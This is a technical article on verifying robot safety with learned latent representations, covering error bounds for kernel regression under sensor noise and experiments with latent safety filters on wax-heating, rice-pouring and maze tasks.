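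They argue that their squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and assume an error of less than 10⁻¹⁰. However, the error bound also depends on the norm of the approximating function, which may be enormous. For example, |x| is continuous and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it is not in the kernel's function space because it has a kink. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a standard result that, for such functions, the norms of interpolating functions grow without limit as data points are added. A close approximation can therefore require a B so large that σB is useless.

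The example of |x| also contradicts the paper's claim that a bound on B requires only a Lipschitz constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, study algorithms that tune a controller on a running machine and try only settings that seem safe. They conclude that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable norm bound from the kind of knowledge they usually have. In their experiments, setting the norm bound too low led to significant safety violations. They recommend relying on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, which an engineer can more easily check against physics.

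Data do not determine the true norm either, because the norm of a function that interpolates the data is only a lower limit on it. Wenzel and colleagues estimate the true norm by adding points and extrapolating the trend. Their method needs noise-free samples and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They also exclude the squared exponential kernel, partly because they consider its function space "rather small".

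Error in the learned coordinate c causes a separate problem. The kernel depends on a physical state only through z and c, so every function in its space gives the same value to two states that share both. If the network for c is slightly wrong, two such states may have different successors, and then no function G describes the data exactly. In the example, if c were the same for all states, G(1, c) would have to equal both 0 and 1.1. Training makes such conflicts small on the recorded data, but Reed and colleagues assume that the learned coordinate is accurate and do not bound its error.

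A sensor that does not measure a state variable causes the same conflict. The method can handle information that the encoder discards, because the full training records still contain it, but it cannot compute c from a quantity that was never recorded.

### Sensor error in the training pairs

The paper leaves noise in the latent space as an open question. The following argument uses the paper's definitions but is not in the paper. Suppose measurement error shifts every recorded state by a distance of at most n but does not affect the dynamics. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, both latent states in a training pair are off by at most Kn. For the robot, errors of up to 0.01 in each of the 26 state coordinates give n = 0.01√26 ≈ 0.051.

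The mapping of unsafe and goal regions remains valid under measurement noise. Its samples come from regions the engineer specified, not from sensors, and the argument works for any encoder of the required type, including one trained on noisy data. The noise also does not affect the inclusion g(z), which is defined using only the true dynamics and the encoder.

The error bound for the regression fails first. Close to a training input, σ is almost zero, so the bound is almost zero too, but the prediction there reproduces a noisy output recorded for a noisy input. More data make σ smaller without reducing the noise. The computed set may then miss a true successor, and the table of cells may lack a transition. In that case the proof of the theorem no longer holds, because it requires every encoded trajectory to follow recorded transitions.

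The bound is easy to correct when only the outputs have errors. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* proves that if each output is off by at most s, adding sA to the bound is enough, where A is the sum of the absolute values of the prediction weights. For noisy outputs and exact inputs, s would be Kn.

The theorem assumes exact inputs, and noisy ones also bias the fit, as in the scalar system. A repair is possible if f has a known Lipschitz constant F. Treat the recorded state x + v as an exact input. The correct output for this input is E(f(x + v)), while the recorded one is E(f(x) + v⁺), where v⁺ is the error in the second reading. They differ by at most

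KFn + Kn = Kn(1 + F),

so the bound becomes σB + Kn(1 + F)A. This also covers the error in c, because the network computes c from the same recorded state. With K = F = 1, n = 0.051 and A = 1.5, the extra term is 0.15 at every latent state, a large amount in a latent domain that is, say, two units wide. For the lidar robot, the repair is not available. No finite F exists, since a tiny change in position can change a measured distance by several units.

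The same paper has a tighter, probabilistic bound for zero-mean noise, but it does not fit this problem well. Sensor noise with zero mean generally has a nonzero mean after passing through a nonlinear encoder. The proof also needs a bound that holds at all latent states at once. According to *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the corollary meant to provide this covers only one state at a time.

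Noise also matters after the proof is complete. To use the result, the engineer has to know which cell the robot starts in, but the encoded reading may be off by up to Kn, so every cell within that distance of the reading must have passed. The engineer needs to check this only at the start.

If the robot steers by noisy lidar, its next position differs from the one f predicts for the true distances. The software then has to widen every transition by the largest effect such a steering error can have on the next latent state, as it would for a gust of wind.

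## A cooking robot that cannot see temperature or contents

The lidar robot was verified using recordings of its full state. A kitchen robot usually has only a camera, and equations for melting wax or spilling rice are hard to write. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters for such tasks. A latent safety filter checks each action proposed by the robot's task controller and replaces actions that seem likely to lead to a failure.

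### A value function learned from predictions

The filter starts with a world model, which encodes camera images as a latent state z and predicts the next latent state z′ for any action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, returns a positive score for safe states and a negative one for failures. The value function V combines the two:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over all actions. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable.

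Suppose a robot holds a pan over a hotplate and the current score is 0.5. The next state has a value of 0.4 if the robot lifts the pan and −0.2 if it keeps still. V is then 0.4, so the robot can still avoid failure. If the task controller proposes keeping still, the filter overrides it and makes the robot lift the pan.

With two or three state variables, software can compute V on a grid. Nakamura and colleagues' latent state has 544 dimensions, too many for a grid. They instead use reinforcement learning, trained on the world model's predictions rather than on the real robot, to obtain a neural network that approximates V and a fallback policy that chooses the safest action. Nothing bounds the error of this approximation. Reinforcement learning tries only some of the possible transitions, whereas Reed and colleagues' table of cells includes them all. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that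 errors in the world model, classifier and value function combine, so their implementation has no formal assurance. Even an exact V would assure safety only within the robot's representation of the world.

### Melting wax and pouring rice

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such filters on two tasks where a camera misses something important. (Later versions are titled *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*)

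In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could only move it up or down. The task controller kept the pan still, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. An infrared camera on the robot's wrist supplied the labels. The wax counted as overheated once its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to an average temperature of 77 °C. The team recorded 180 runs with a human operator. They trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, then tested each 20 times. The filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the filter with only colour images failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials.

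The colour-only filter did react to the danger. On average it took over at an infrared brightness of 0.59, below the limit of 0.75, though this varied widely. But its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a failure. If the predicted value is −0.2 for lifting and −0.1 for keeping still, the fallback policy keeps still. (A trial also ended when the filter's own classifier reported a failure, so the wax may not have overheated in all 17 trials.)

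A similar mistake occurred in a simulation where a vehicle heats up on a hot plate, but colour images show the damage only after it leaves. The filter trained on these images stopped the vehicle on the plate, where no damage would become visible. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off the plate before it overheated.

The second task was to pour rice from an opaque bottle without spilling it. The filter checks the task controller's plans directly, without a value function. The controller proposes a sequence of 16 actions, which takes about a second, and the world model predicts the resulting images. A classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each predicted image. If the highest estimate is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the sequence and plans again. Otherwise it holds still.

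Kim and colleagues trained the models on 650 recorded runs and tested them in 50 trials. The image-only model predicted a low probability of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor did so only once.

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because colour images do not show whether the current state is safe. The rice problem is a prediction gap, because an image shows whether rice has spilled but not whether tilting the bottle will spill it, which depends on the contents. More recordings from the same camera may not close either gap, just as more blood tests could not make the drug system structurally identifiable.

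### How much the images reveal about safety

To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, the amount by which an image X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y. They divide it by the initial uncertainty:

[H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the image is known. The measure is 0 if images reveal nothing about safety and 1 if they determine it. H(Y|X) is unknown, so the average logarithmic loss of a linear classifier trained on the encoded images is used instead. With unlimited test data, this loss can't be smaller than H(Y|X), so the computed measure is a lower bound on the true value.

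For example, if 10% of states are unsafe, the entropy is 0.325. A classifier that gives every image a 10% probability of being unsafe also has a loss of 0.325, so the measure is 0, even though the classifier is right 90% of the time if it labels every image with the more likely answer, "safe". A loss of 0.065 would give a measure of 0.8.

For the wax, the measure was 0.221 with colour images, 0.801 with infrared and 0.853 with both. The classifiers' accuracies were much closer together, at 87%, 97% and 98%. These estimates come from only four test runs, and infrared images had an advantage because the labels also came from them. A low value can also mean that the encoder dropped the information or that a linear classifier could not extract it.

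A sequence of images may reveal more than a single image, so Kim and colleagues gave each world model five successive time steps, which cover less than two seconds of the wax recordings, and checked whether it classified the current state correctly. For the rollout measure, they then had the model predict 16 steps ahead without further images and compared the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones. The table converts their wax results into error rates.

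| Error | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Safe current state classified as unsafe | 15% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe current state classified as safe | 0% | 1% |
| Safe outcome predicted to be unsafe | 16% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe outcome predicted to be safe | 19% | 20% |

Both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe outcomes. Infrared mainly reduced false alarms. These matter because the fallback policy learns from the models' predictions and avoids any action that seems to end in failure, including lifting the pan.

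Kim and colleagues report F₁ scores of 0.921 and 0.999 for classifying current states, which makes the gap look small. They calculated these scores with "safe" as the class to detect, and about 90% of the states were safe. With "unsafe" as the class to detect, the same results give F₁ scores of 0.61 and 0.99.

The rollout measure is essential for detecting a prediction gap. An image-only model can correctly classify an upright bottle as safe but be unable to predict what happens when the robot tilts it.

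### Infrared training and a stricter threshold

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared images. The robot therefore needs no infrared camera once deployed. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The mutual-information measure for its encoder was only 0.15, so the training had not made single images more informative. Instead, the model had learned how temperature changes over time and how lifting the pan affects it. In the rollouts, false alarms fell from 16% to 9% of safe outcomes. (This assumes that two columns of the printed table are swapped. Otherwise the share of unsafe outcomes would not match the other tables.)

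The filter still could not detect exactly when the wax was about to overheat. It took over earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The method also depends on the colour images containing some clue to the temperature, such as visible melting.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept both models and adjusted the threshold with conformal calibration:

1. From each calibration run with a spill, take the action sequence that caused it.
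2. Record the highest spill probability that the model predicted for this sequence.
3. Set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of new spill-causing sequences, here 12%, will fall below it.

With 50 calibration spills, the threshold is the sixth-lowest recorded probability. If a new spill-causing sequence comes from the same distribution, its probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

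The filter stopped any sequence whose predicted spill probability reached the threshold, which was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the image-only model. The image-only threshold had to be this low because that model had given some spills a very low probability. When the bottle was empty and could not spill, the filter let the robot pour in only 18% of trials using the image-only model, compared with 60% using the model with touch.

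The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new spill-causing sequences, and does not limit the number of spills per task. After a refusal, the controller proposes another sequence. If it proposed five spill-causing sequences in a row, each with an independent 12% chance of acceptance, the chance of a spill would be 47%. The filter also changes which situations the robot encounters, so new sequences may not resemble those from the calibration runs.

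Calibration works with any model, however poor, because it only moves the threshold. But it cannot help the model distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. If both bottles produce the same latent state and the robot proposes the same actions, the filter must either accept the actions in both cases or reject them in both.

### The overlap between safe and unsafe actions

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Mootz and colleagues, introduces a measure of how many safe actions a filter must refuse for this reason. Computing this measure requires only recorded actions, each labeled by whether it ended safely, whereas the fiber defect requires the true state.

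Recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues group similar combinations of latent state and action into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Here is an example with four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain unsafe actions, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100 = 50%.

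Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must accept none of the recorded unsafe actions. It then has to refuse every cell that contains one, including all the safe actions in that cell. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches this minimum.

Rare unsafe actions have a large effect on the overlap. In the example, a filter that also accepted cell B would reject only 20% of the safe actions but let through one of the 20 unsafe ones. The overlap also depends on the number of cells, since very small cells would hardly ever contain both kinds of action. Encoders can therefore be compared only at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also separate actions within a cell, so the minimum does not apply to it.

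### A block that the encoder ignores

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block stands in a random place. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two camera images that show the block. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and if it rejects them, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

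The team compared three latent states. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the second from a world model trained with them. The third came from a small separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each had its own classifier, calibrated to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions on average. The planner used the original world model throughout.

| | World model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
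|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more wall collisions than the other two filters, which often stopped the ball altogether.

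All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions, as calibrated, but the first accepted 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The calibration limits only the average share accepted over all unsafe actions, most of which involved walls, not the share for each kind of danger. The guarantee also applies only to the random actions in the recordings, not to those a planner chooses.

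To test whether each encoder registered the block, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The proposed action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The world model's latent states were almost identical within each pair, and its filter distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs. Training with labels raised this to 10% of pairs, and the separate encoder achieved 86%.

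The separate encoder still had the lowest overlap when the resolution changed. With half as many latent cells, its overlap was 52–54%, compared with at least 97% for the other two. With twice as many, it was 37%, compared with at least 78%. But refusals do not depend only on what the latent state contains. A classifier that received the full simulated state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder. The separate encoder probably put the information in a form that was easier to use.

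A second encoder helps here because the camera images show the block. It could not reveal the contents of an opaque bottle from a single image, so the robot needs a touch sensor or informative earlier readings for that task.

To find out which problem applies, an engineer can train a new encoder directly on the safety labels. If the new encoder separates safe from unsafe scenes in new data, the information is in the readings and the original encoder dropped it. If it fails, the sensor may lack the information, but the training may also have been inadequate. Kim and colleagues' mutual-information measure does not by itself show whether the sensor missed the information or the original encoder dropped it, because it uses images that the world model has already encoded.

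### Unfamiliar situations and worst-case predictions

World models can also fail in situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that drives into an obstacle never shown in training. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

Their filter detects such cases with several networks trained to predict the next latent state. If their predictions differ widely, the filter treats the situation as a failure to avoid. In a simulation where a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, this reduced failures from 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter to 20%, but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%. The threshold for disagreement also comes from conformal calibration, but the guarantee limits only false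 alarms in familiar situations, not missed dangers.

This check would not reveal what is in the bottle. Suppose all the bottles in the training data looked alike and half were full. Every network would learn that tilting a bottle causes a spill half the time. The networks would agree, so the check would find nothing unusual. Seo and colleagues subtract the uncertainty that each network predicts by itself, including uncertainty due to partial observation, because they want to measure only the uncertainty due to a lack of training data.

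Networks can also make similar wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car enters a slippery area where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement between the networks stayed low, but the gap between predicted and encoded latent states grew, which made the paper's filter more conservative.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026) address hidden factors more directly in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. They train the value function against the worst plausible next latent state instead of the average one. They use conformal calibration to set how far this state may differ from the prediction, and they exclude latent states that look unlike the training data.

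In one simulation, a robot tilted one block to slide another off it. The physical properties were fixed, but the images did not show the exact angle and position of the blocks. Compared with an ordinary latent safety filter, the method reduced failures from 39% to 18% with one task controller and from 35% to 25% with another. When the method did not exclude unfamiliar latent states, there were almost no failures, but the robot never completed the task. In another test, a real robot slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The camera could not measure the friction, and the method reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

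Seo and Bajcsy note that the method helps only if the real next state is among those considered plausible. If both outcomes count as plausible for the opaque bottle, the robot would have to plan for a spill every time, so it would not pour from empty bottles either.
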